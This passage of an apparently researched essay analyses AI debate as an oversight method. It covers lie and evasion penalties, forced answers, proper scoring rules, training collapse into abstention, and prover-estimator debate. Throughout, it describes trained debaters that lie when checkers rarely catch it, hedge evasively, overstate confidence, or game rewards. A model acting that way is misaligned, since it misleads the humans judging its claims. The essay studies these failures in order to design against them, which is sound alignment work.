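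A debater might also deny everything, much as a lawyer might object to everything. Courts can make a party that wrongly refused an admission pay for the proof, unless it had reasonable grounds to refuse. In debate, the developer could deduct a small amount when a checker shows that a denied claim was true. This is also a lie penalty, so a large deduction would push an unsure debater towards "don't know". The exception for reasonable grounds matters in debate too, because an honest debater will sometimes deny a claim that turns out to be true.

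### Vague claims

The second rule makes scepticism part of the protocol, whereas the disclosure argument relies on the judge thinking to assume the worst. If a debater writes that the login page "does not handle input safely", the opponent can point out that this might refer only to a missing limit on the length of names. The debater then has one chance to be more specific. If it declines, the judge must assume that it meant only the missing limit.

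Before a debater has to clarify a claim, the opponent should have to identify what is vague about it and what details it wants. Rule 12 requires the same of a party that demands a clearer version of a complaint too vague to answer. Without this requirement, an opponent could call every sentence vague and use up the debater's word limit on clarifications.

Sometimes the judge only needs to fix one meaning for the whole debate, and it doesn't have to be the weakest. The prime-number argument fails under either reading of "between 5 and 10", as long as the debater can't switch between them.

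Federal law puts more limits on assuming the worst about a party. Under Rule 8, judges must interpret the parties' claims and defences "so as to do justice". Under Rule 37, a judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that should have kept them only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the party was careless, the judge can still repair the harm to the other side.

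This caution makes sense for debate because honest uncertainty can look like evasion. Suppose 30 of every 100 hedged answers are evasive, and a checker flags 80% of those but also 20% of the honest ones. It would penalise 24 evasive answers and 14 honest ones, so more than a third of the penalties would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but people who labelled politicians' answers agreed only moderately about which were evasive.

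The best remedy is probably to accept "I don't know" if it comes with a reason and a probability. The debater who can't see the library version could say so and give its estimate of 70%. This follows Rule 36, which excuses ignorance only after reasonable inquiry. The stated reason is itself a precise claim, so if a debater has seen the library version and denies it, a checker can catch the lie. Catching such lies matters because the sanctions in the experiment by Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner mostly turned lies into false claims of ignorance.

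A debater could still give a true reason that has little to do with its doubt, so the checker needs independent evidence of what the debater believes. It could ask saved copies of the debater the same question outside the debate and compare their probabilities with the stated one. If the copies answer 98% and the debater answers 55%, the debater has probably over-hedged. This only works if the copies have no reason to hide their beliefs, which a developer can't assume once the debater's training reward depends on the copies' answers.

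### Compulsory answers

A debater that must answer "yes" or "no" can't rely on an implication. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether people deceive less when they have to state the lie outright. At Texas A&M University in 2021, 159 people played a game in groups of three. Two in each group were workers, and the software told each of them privately whether they were an expert or a beginner in that round. The third person made no choices but earned $5 if both workers' choices matched their true types, $3 if one did and $1 if neither did. If two beginners both passed themselves off as experts, each earned more than if both had been truthful, at the third person's expense.

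In the neutral version, workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". In the explicit version, the payoffs were the same, but they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Beginners chose the deceptive option about 80% of the time with neutral labels and 35% of the time when choosing it meant typing a false statement.

Two other versions let workers decline to answer. In these, deceptive choices by beginners fell from about 68% with neutral labels to 40% with explicit statements. Only about 5% of beginners declined in the neutral version and 9% in the explicit one, perhaps because declining gained them nothing. If one worker left the question blank, the rules treated the blank as the opposite of the other worker's report. Debaters might decline much more often if doing so were safer.

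A compulsory question has a similar effect in a debate. The debater defending the login page may write that the code passed last year's review, but the opponent can ask, "Can a visitor read another customer's record?" A debater that knows about the flaw must then admit it or lie outright.

However, the subjects in this experiment were people, and a model trained only to win may not share their dislike of lying. Beginners also had little incentive to lie. If a worker had claimed either type, lying to them didn't change the beginner's own pay in that round and only raised the other worker's pay. A small dislike of lying could therefore change a beginner's choice, while a debater may lose the debate by telling the truth. For a model, the main benefit of a compulsory answer is probably that a checker can mark a flat "no" as false, which it can't do with a misleading hint. If so, the rule would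 also need a lie penalty.

#### Forced guesses

Combining the two causes problems when a debater is unsure. Suppose it is 70% sure that line 42 is exploitable, L is 5, and the checker penalises 50% of false claims and 2% of true ones, as before. Answering "yes" loses 0.82 on average, and answering "no" loses 1.78. Leaving aside any effect on the verdict, the debater will refuse to answer if the evasion penalty is below 0.82. If the penalty is higher, it will answer "yes" and sound certain to the judge, though it is only 70% sure.

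A debater that is 90% sure loses only 0.34 on average by answering "yes", so an evasion penalty of 0.5 would make it answer, while a debater that is 70% sure would decline. That is a sensible result, but the right penalty depends on L and on the checker, and the judge still learns nothing from the debater that declines.

Letting debaters answer with a probability avoids the guess. The developer can then use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives debaters the best expected score when they state their true belief. One such rule counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then deducts the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. A debater that is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

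Because the debater also wants to win, it will shade the number in its own favour. Suppose that raising the stated probability from 0 to 100% would raise its chance of winning by k, in proportion to the number stated. Let w be the weight on the scoring rule and s the chance that a checker examines the claim and settles it correctly. If the debater's true belief is p, the probability that maximises its expected reward is

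r = p + k / (2ws)

up to a maximum of 100%. With k at 0.3 and s at 0.5, a debater that is 70% sure states 100% when w is 1, 76% when w is 5 and about 72% when w is 20.

A heavier penalty makes the answer more honest here, rather than vaguer as a heavier L does, because the debater must give a number and can't switch to safer wording. If it always states 50%, as Guan and Hou's estimator tended to do, it loses points whenever it knows more than that. The formula assumes that the checker makes no mistakes on the claims it rules on. If the checker does make mistakes, the debater will learn to state the probability that the checker will call the claim true.

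#### Questions with a false premise

An opponent can also ask a question that has no good answer, such as "Has the company fixed the flaw on line 42 yet?" If there was never a flaw, answering either "yes" or "no" concedes that there was one, and giving a probability doesn't avoid the problem.

Rule 36 protects against this in two ways. Each request must state a single matter, and a party that can accept only part of it may admit that part and deny or qualify the rest. A debate could also let debaters answer that the question assumes something false, provided they name the assumption. Here the debater would write, "This assumes that line 42 had a flaw, which I deny." The opponent can then argue about whether the flaw existed, which is the question that matters.

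Dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments often complained that questions were too poorly specified to answer, so some would overuse this reply. Requiring them to name the assumption makes the complaint checkable. The developer could also impose a small penalty on whichever side is wrong about it, as Rule 37 does in disputes over evasive answers. The debater would be penalised for objecting to a reasonable assumption, and the opponent for asking a trick question. Neither should be penalised when both positions were justified.

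### Rewards for informative claims

The last rule increases the reward for precision. This raises *a* in the penalty inequality, so L can be larger before an honest debater becomes vague. The rule has the advantage that nobody has to accuse a debater of evasion, and an honest debater with little to report only earns less.

Rewarding debaters for the number of true claims would encourage padding, as happened when researchers rewarded models for detail. Lawyers can do the same by hiding a useful document among thousands of useless ones. The discovery rules therefore require a party to produce documents as it normally keeps them or to organise and label them to match the requests. A party that answers a written question by pointing to its business records must specify which ones, in enough detail for the other side to find them as easily as the party itself could.

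The rules could also require debaters to name the disputed point that each claim addresses. This would make irrelevant claims easier to spot, but a debater could name a disputed point for almost any claim.

Rewarding a claim's effect on the judge would be better. On training questions with known answers, the judge could state the probability of each answer before and after every claim, and the debater could earn the base-2 logarithm of the right answer's new probability divided by its old one. A claim that moves the judge from 50% to 80% on the right answer earns 0.68, and a true but irrelevant claim that leaves the judge at 80% earns nothing. Splitting a claim in two doesn't raise the reward. If the first half moves the judge from 50% to 60% and the second from 60% to 80%, they earn 0.26 and 0.42, which add up to the same 0.68.

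The measure is only as reliable as the judge. If long or confident answers impress the judge, a debater on the right side will still be rewarded for padding. Requiring a checker to verify each claim first would stop false claims from earning a reward, but true claims could still impress the judge for bad reasons.

The reward also creates a problem for a debater on the wrong side, which earns points by giving the judge evidence against its own case. Suppose that moving the judge 30 percentage points towards the right answer lowers this debater's chance of winning by the same amount. If the developer multiplies the reward by more than about 0.44, the debater scores higher by helping its opponent. The judge would get the right answer on that question, but the opponent would get less practice against a determined liar. A smaller multiplier keeps the two sides opposed but gives the debater on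 the wrong side little reason to stop being vague.

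## Penalising error and penalising evasion compared

A lie penalty makes precise claims riskier, and an evasion penalty discourages vague ones, so a developer who imposes both partly offsets one with the other. The earlier numbers illustrate this effect for three debaters who all want the manager to believe that the login page has a flaw.

Three debaters can each make a precise claim about line 42. The first is 90% confident that its claim is true, the second is 60% confident, and the third knows its claim is false. As before, a precise claim adds 0.30 to the expected reward from the verdict and a vague one adds 0.10. The checker penalises half of all false claims and 2% of true ones, so the debaters' exposures, meaning their chances of being penalised for the precise claim, are 0.068, 0.212 and 0.5. V is the average evasion penalty on a vague claim, which is the size of the penalty multiplied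 by the chance that the debater incurs it.

| Lie penalty L | Evasion charge V | Vague claim, any debater | Precise claim, 90% confident | Precise claim, 60% confident | Precise claim, liar | Who is precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.76 | −2.20 | Nobody |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.76 | −2.20 | The 90% debater |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.90 | −0.04 | −0.76 | −2.20 | Both honest debaters |
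| 5 | 2.5 | −2.40 | −0.04 | −0.76 | −2.20 | Everybody |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.70 | The 90% debater |

With the lie penalty L at 5, the confident debater names the line once the vagueness penalty V exceeds 0.14. The 60% debater does so above 0.86, and above 2.30 even the liar would rather risk the lie penalty than take the vagueness penalty.

Suppose the manager meets these three kinds of debater equally often. When V is 0.2, a flat claim about line 42 is true 90% of the time. When V is 1.0, it is true 75% of the time, because the manager can't tell the 60% debater from the 90% one. When V is 2.5, it is true half the time. A very heavy evasion charge makes every debater precise, whereas a very heavy lie penalty makes them vague, but in both cases the manager can't tell who is right.

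### One inequality for both penalties

A precise claim is worth a − xL and a vague one is now worth b − V, so precision pays when

x < (a − b + V) / L

Raising V and lowering L both raise the highest exposure at which a debater will still be precise. With L at 2 and no evasion charge, that limit is 0.10, which means a debater has to be about 83% confident to make the precise claim. With L at 5, a V of 0.3 gives the same limit. Either pair has the same effect on whether a debater facing these two options makes the precise claim, but the pairs differ in other ways.

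One difference is which debaters are penalised. Under the lighter pair (L at 2, V at 0), the 60% debater gives its vague answer and keeps the 0.10. Under the heavier pair (L at 5, V at 0.3), it gives the same answer and ends up at −0.20, the same as the liar. The extra 0.30 penalty gives the judge no more information.

But the heavier pair gives a stronger incentive to be precise. For the 90% debater, precision beats vagueness by 0.16 under the heavier pair and by only 0.064 under the lighter one. Verdicts vary a lot from debate to debate, so training might pick up the larger difference sooner.

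The pairs also depend on different numbers, and nobody has measured any of them in a debate. Under the heavier pair, if the checker catches vague claims a third as often as the developer expected, V falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.06, and the 90% debater switches to vague claims. The lighter pair doesn't depend on catching vague claims, but it relies entirely on the judge preferring precise ones. If a precise claim gained only 0.10 more than a vague one, the limit under the lighter pair would fall to 0.05 and the 90% debater would again switch to vague claims, while under the heavier pair the limit would be 0.08 and it would stay precise. If the checker sometimes penalises precise claims by mistake, V in the inequality is the average penalty on vague claims minus the average penalty on precise ones, so a careless checker weakens the incentive to be precise even though it still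 imposes penalties.

The biggest difference is in claims that nobody asked for. Suppose a debater has answered every question and is considering adding an invented customer complaint. The complaint would raise its chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and the checker has a 5% chance of catching it. At L = 5 the expected penalty is 0.25, which outweighs the gain. At L = 2 it is only 0.10, so the debater does better by lying. V doesn't affect this choice, because leaving out an invented complaint isn't evasion. Lowering L therefore gives up some deterrence against lies that are rarely caught, which a developer can avoid by keeping L high and adding a charge for evasion.

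But the same reasoning applies to true claims. Suppose the 90% debater could volunteer a second precise claim worth 0.20. It withholds the claim at L = 5, where the expected penalty is 0.34, and makes it at L = 2, where the expected penalty is 0.14. An evasion penalty can recover the withheld claim only if the opponent asks about it, and the opponent has no reason to ask about a fact that would help the other side.

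### What happens when "I don't know" has a price

There is some evidence on how trained models respond to a penalty like V, though it again comes from single models without an opponent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The paper varied the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to +0.3, and a negative reward works like a penalty for evasion.

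| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With a penalty of 0.25 for declining to answer, the Granite model went from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them. Per hundred questions, it gave 31 more correct answers and 40 more wrong ones. The same penalty led Qwen to give about 4 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones, and doubling it to 0.5 added another 6 wrong answers and almost no correct ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so the small differences could be chance. Still, Qwen's results resemble those in the three-debater table,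 where a small penalty brings out some knowledge and raising it further mostly brings out guesses.

Penalising only unjustified abstention should do less damage. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, with a penalty for abstaining only on the answerable ones. Without the penalty, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Adding it recovered much of that accuracy, although the model became somewhat worse at refusing unanswerable questions. The developers knew in advance which questions had answers, but in a debate someone would have to decide whether the debater could have answered.

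*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models sometimes stop answering altogether, as happened to the small model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained under their heaviest penalty. Let π be the probability that a model answers. The reward's effect on π during training is proportional to π(1 − π). So is the effect of a second term, which most training methods include to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. This factor is 0.25 when π is 50%, but only about 0.01 when π is 1%, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no correction from either source. Meanwhile, its average reward rises towards zero, the score for declining everything, which looks like progress to the developer.

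Che and colleagues also found that a popular training method can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The method generates a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards relative to the group. If the model declines to answer in seven of eight responses and answers wrongly in the other, the wrong answer gets the same rescaled reward whether it lost 1 point or 10. Once answers are that rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1, whatever penalty the developer chose. The theorems don't exactly cover ordinary language models, but the researchers reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

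Their collapse can happen only if answering everything scores worse than declining everything. A penalty for evasion can remove that condition by lowering the score for silence. The results from Jha and colleagues fit this. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right, so answering everything would have scored −0.06 on average. Granite mostly fell silent when silence scored 0, which is better than −0.06, but not when silence scored −0.25, which is worse. Qwen would have scored +0.35 by answering everything, which is better than every reward for silence in the table, and it never fell silent completely.

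So a modest penalty may help more in training than the inequality suggests. Che and colleagues prefer a different remedy. They make the model always give an answer and a confidence, score both, and decide which answers to withhold only after training. This also avoids a practical problem with fixed penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each size of penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and abstention, so a developer who wants a different one has to train again.

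### Penalties that grow with stated confidence

A fixed lie penalty treats "line 42 is exploitable" and "there is a 60% chance that line 42 is exploitable" either as equally false or as impossible to compare. A penalty that depends on the stated confidence can differ between them. Irving and colleagues proposed stating a confidence for each point for this reason, though they warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

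The rule a judge uses to compare two debaters' stated confidences can affect whether they learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training debaters to win would teach them to overstate their confidence.

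The proposed solution is to train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule instead of their chance of winning. The suggested rule is logarithmic and measures how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. In the example, the exaggerator gains 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false. The exaggerator loses about 0.12 bits on average, so the honest 98% is the better answer.

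Both halves of the solution are necessary. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that choosing a single winner by the highest total score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even if the scoring rule is proper. Only a competition with a random element can avoid this entirely. A debate could set each debater's reward to the difference between its score and its opponent's, or pick the winner by a lottery whose odds depend on that difference. If the judge simply declared the higher scorer the winner, the exaggeration would return.

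The Brier rule, the squared-difference rule described earlier, is easier to work with. The table shows each of the three debaters' average loss, ignoring any effect on the verdict.

| Stated probability that line 42 is exploitable | 90% debater | 60% debater | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 90% | **0.09** | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.18 | **0.24** | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
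| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.00** |

Each debater loses least by stating what it believes. The 90% debater loses 0.09 on average by saying 90% and 0.25 by saying 50%. The incentive is much weaker for the 60% debater, whose average loss is only 0.01 lower if it says 60% instead of 50%. The Brier rule also barely separates 98% from 99.99%, where the average losses differ by only 0.0004.

Debaters that also want to win will still overstate their confidence. With the earlier values and a weight of 5, all three add 6 points and say 96%, 66% and 6%. A manager who knows this can subtract the 6 points. With a weight of 1, they add 30 points, and any debater who is at least 70% sure says 100%, so the manager can't tell those debaters apart. The three debaters in the example still give different answers, because the 90% debater says 100%, the 60% debater says 90% and the liar says 30%. When L was 5 and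 evasion wasn't penalised, all three gave the same vague complaint.

#### Sharp penalties and surely wrong answers

The logarithmic rule is harsher than the Brier rule because its penalty has no upper limit. A debater that says 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points. The unlimited penalty makes the rule better at catching slight exaggerations but causes its own form of evasion, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

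They train a model to give an answer and a confidence, and reward it with 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, it earns p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. With the logarithmic loss (using natural logarithms), a model that is 50% sure of its best answer earns −0.19 on average by giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which scores better whenever the model is less than about 65% sure of its best answer. The logarithmic scoring rule is proper, but its penalty is too heavy here and again makes a useless statement the safest one.

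In experiments with the Brier version, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 62.1% of questions correctly on a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On other kinds of questions, the gap was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness. Training can therefore produce fairly accurate confidence estimates on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy, but the estimates are much less reliable on unfamiliar questions, which are the kind debate is meant for. Unlike debaters, these models also didn't have to persuade anyone.

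### Choosing what gets scored

All these benefits require the debater to state a probability for a particular claim. If it can choose the claim, it can write "Code that accepts input from strangers deserves careful review", give it a probability of 100%, and avoid any penalty.

With a scoring weight of 5 and half of claims checked, the 90% debater's average loss for an honest 90% on line 42 is 5 × 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.225, ignoring the shading. That leaves it with 0.075 of the 0.30 it gains from the verdict. If the empty claim is worth 0.10, like the vague one, the debater should choose the empty claim, so the same heavy weight that made its number honest also leads it to avoid the question.

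Forecasters have the same incentive. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probabilities. A forecaster whose average loss is 0.09 should avoid every event with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Giving any probability between 30% and 70% would make their average worse whatever the outcome. Language models do much the same. For every training method that produced long answers, Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two-fifths of those answers.

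One possible fix is to adapt the earlier reward for informative claims so that it depends on how much the debater improves on the judge's own Brier score. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that line 42 is exploitable, the manager's Brier loss is 0.25. If the debater honestly reports 90%, the expected loss falls to 0.09, so the debater's expected reward is 0.16. The empty claim earns nothing, because the manager already accepted it. Sempere and Lawsen note that the incentive to skip questions largely disappears when forecasters try to maximise the total of such relative scores instead of the average.

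This scoring rule also rewards surprising trivia. If the manager has no idea who wrote the database library and the debater is certain, naming its author earns 0.25, more than the claim about line 42. The protocol has to tie scoring to the disputed question in some other way. It could let the opponent choose the claims, as the compulsory-answer rule does, or accept only claims that would settle the question if true.

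### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025 by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, takes the latter approach. A round between the prover, who defends an answer, and the estimator works like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low.
2. The prover offers a set of smaller claims. An agreed rule determines whether the current claim is true, given which of the smaller ones are true.
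3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier number. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, the human judge rules on the claim directly, and the estimator's number has to match the ruling.

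Suppose the estimator gives a 70% chance that line 42 is exploitable. The prover says this is too low and claims that the text from the name box reaches the database unaltered and that the installed library version doesn't neutralise it. If the estimator gives these two claims probabilities of 95% and 90% and treats them as independent, the implied chance that the line is exploitable rises to 85.5%. The prover gains the increase of 0.155, multiplied by a factor for that round.

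The estimator could have stayed consistent by assigning both claims a probability of about 84%. But if both are true, it is wrong by 16 points about a smaller claim, and the prover can pursue that claim until the judge rules on it. Rewards grow from round to round, so the loss from getting caught late outweighs anything the estimator gained by being wrong earlier. Answering 50% to everything doesn't help it either, because the prover gains 0.5 each time the judge can settle a claim.

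The prover can't evade by overwhelming the estimator with detail. Suppose it offers 100 smaller claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will almost certainly be true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains very little. The estimator only has to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, whereas in the older recursive debates it would have had to find the false claim. This protocol probably handles honest uncertainty better than any other debate protocol so far.

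Honest provers with long, delicate arguments are at a disadvantage. Suppose all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator that wants to keep its overall number at 70% can give each claim 99.6%. The prover can again gain almost nothing, and the protocol rejects the argument because it can't distinguish this case from the one with a hidden error. To win, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, in which small errors about the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. For example, if a drug worked in two-thirds of published studies, a few bad studies won't change the majority. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, so the paper suggests handling them with computer-checked proofs.

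The guarantees are also theoretical and hold on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims per round. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. In the drug example, where an error in the studies can grow at most fourfold by the time it reaches the conclusion, an honest prover in a debate five levels deep is guaranteed only about 1/4,000 of a point, which is a weak training signal.

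*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems without probabilities. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones and commits to "true" or "false" for each. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her claims to examine next. If Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob wins immediately, because a single bad paper would reverse the majority. If she says two-thirds support her but most are actually against her, she must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick at random from the papers she counts as support, with at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she misdescribed.

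In this version, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. The version is also easier to run. But it requires commitment, much as a heavy lie penalty does. The guarantee for Alice assumes that she gets every smaller claim right. If she is honest but wrong about one supporting paper in ten, Bob will pick a wrong one about a tenth of the time, even though her majority would survive the mistake. Bob needs to repeat the debate to catch a liar reliably, but repetition also makes him more likely to catch an honest Alice in a mistake. Prover-estimator debate is lenient towards an unsure estimator, but it makes a similar assumption about its prover, so it gives an unsure prover no guarantee.

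### What each approach asks of people and debaters

| Approach | The judge has to | The checker has to | An honest but unsure debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light lie penalty, no evasion charge | Prefer precise claims to vague ones | Rule on whether claims are false | Can be vague for free |
| Heavy lie penalty with an evasion charge | Allow for guesses that sound certain | Rule on falsehood and on vagueness | Pays for being vague or risks a guess |
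| Scored probabilities | Understand numbers and correct for exaggeration | Settle whether chosen claims are true | States its doubt at a small cost |
| Prover-estimator debate | Rule on one small claim at the end | Apply an agreed rule linking the claims | Does well as estimator, may lose as prover |

Lowering the lie penalty is the easiest fix to try when debaters have become vague, since nobody has to decide what counts as evasion. It makes most sense when the checker catches a good share of lies. If it catches only one in twenty, many lies will still be worth telling under a light penalty, and the developer has more reason to keep L high and add a second kind of checking.

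A developer who adds an evasion charge must also choose its size without seeing how confident the debaters are. In the example, a V of 0.5 works well, but only because the honest debaters happen to be 60% and 90% sure. If the typical honest debater were 75% sure, it would stay vague under that charge, and a charge large enough to make it commit to a claim (above 0.5) would come closer to encouraging guesses. Having debaters state their confidence as a number avoids this problem, because the same rule works at any level of confidence.

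However, the judge has a harder task when debaters state their confidence as numbers. In the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano built for the physics puzzles, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable. A scoring rule can reward debaters correctly for the difference between 96% and 100% only if someone can eventually establish which claims were true, and can do so for enough claims to reveal a difference of four percentage points.
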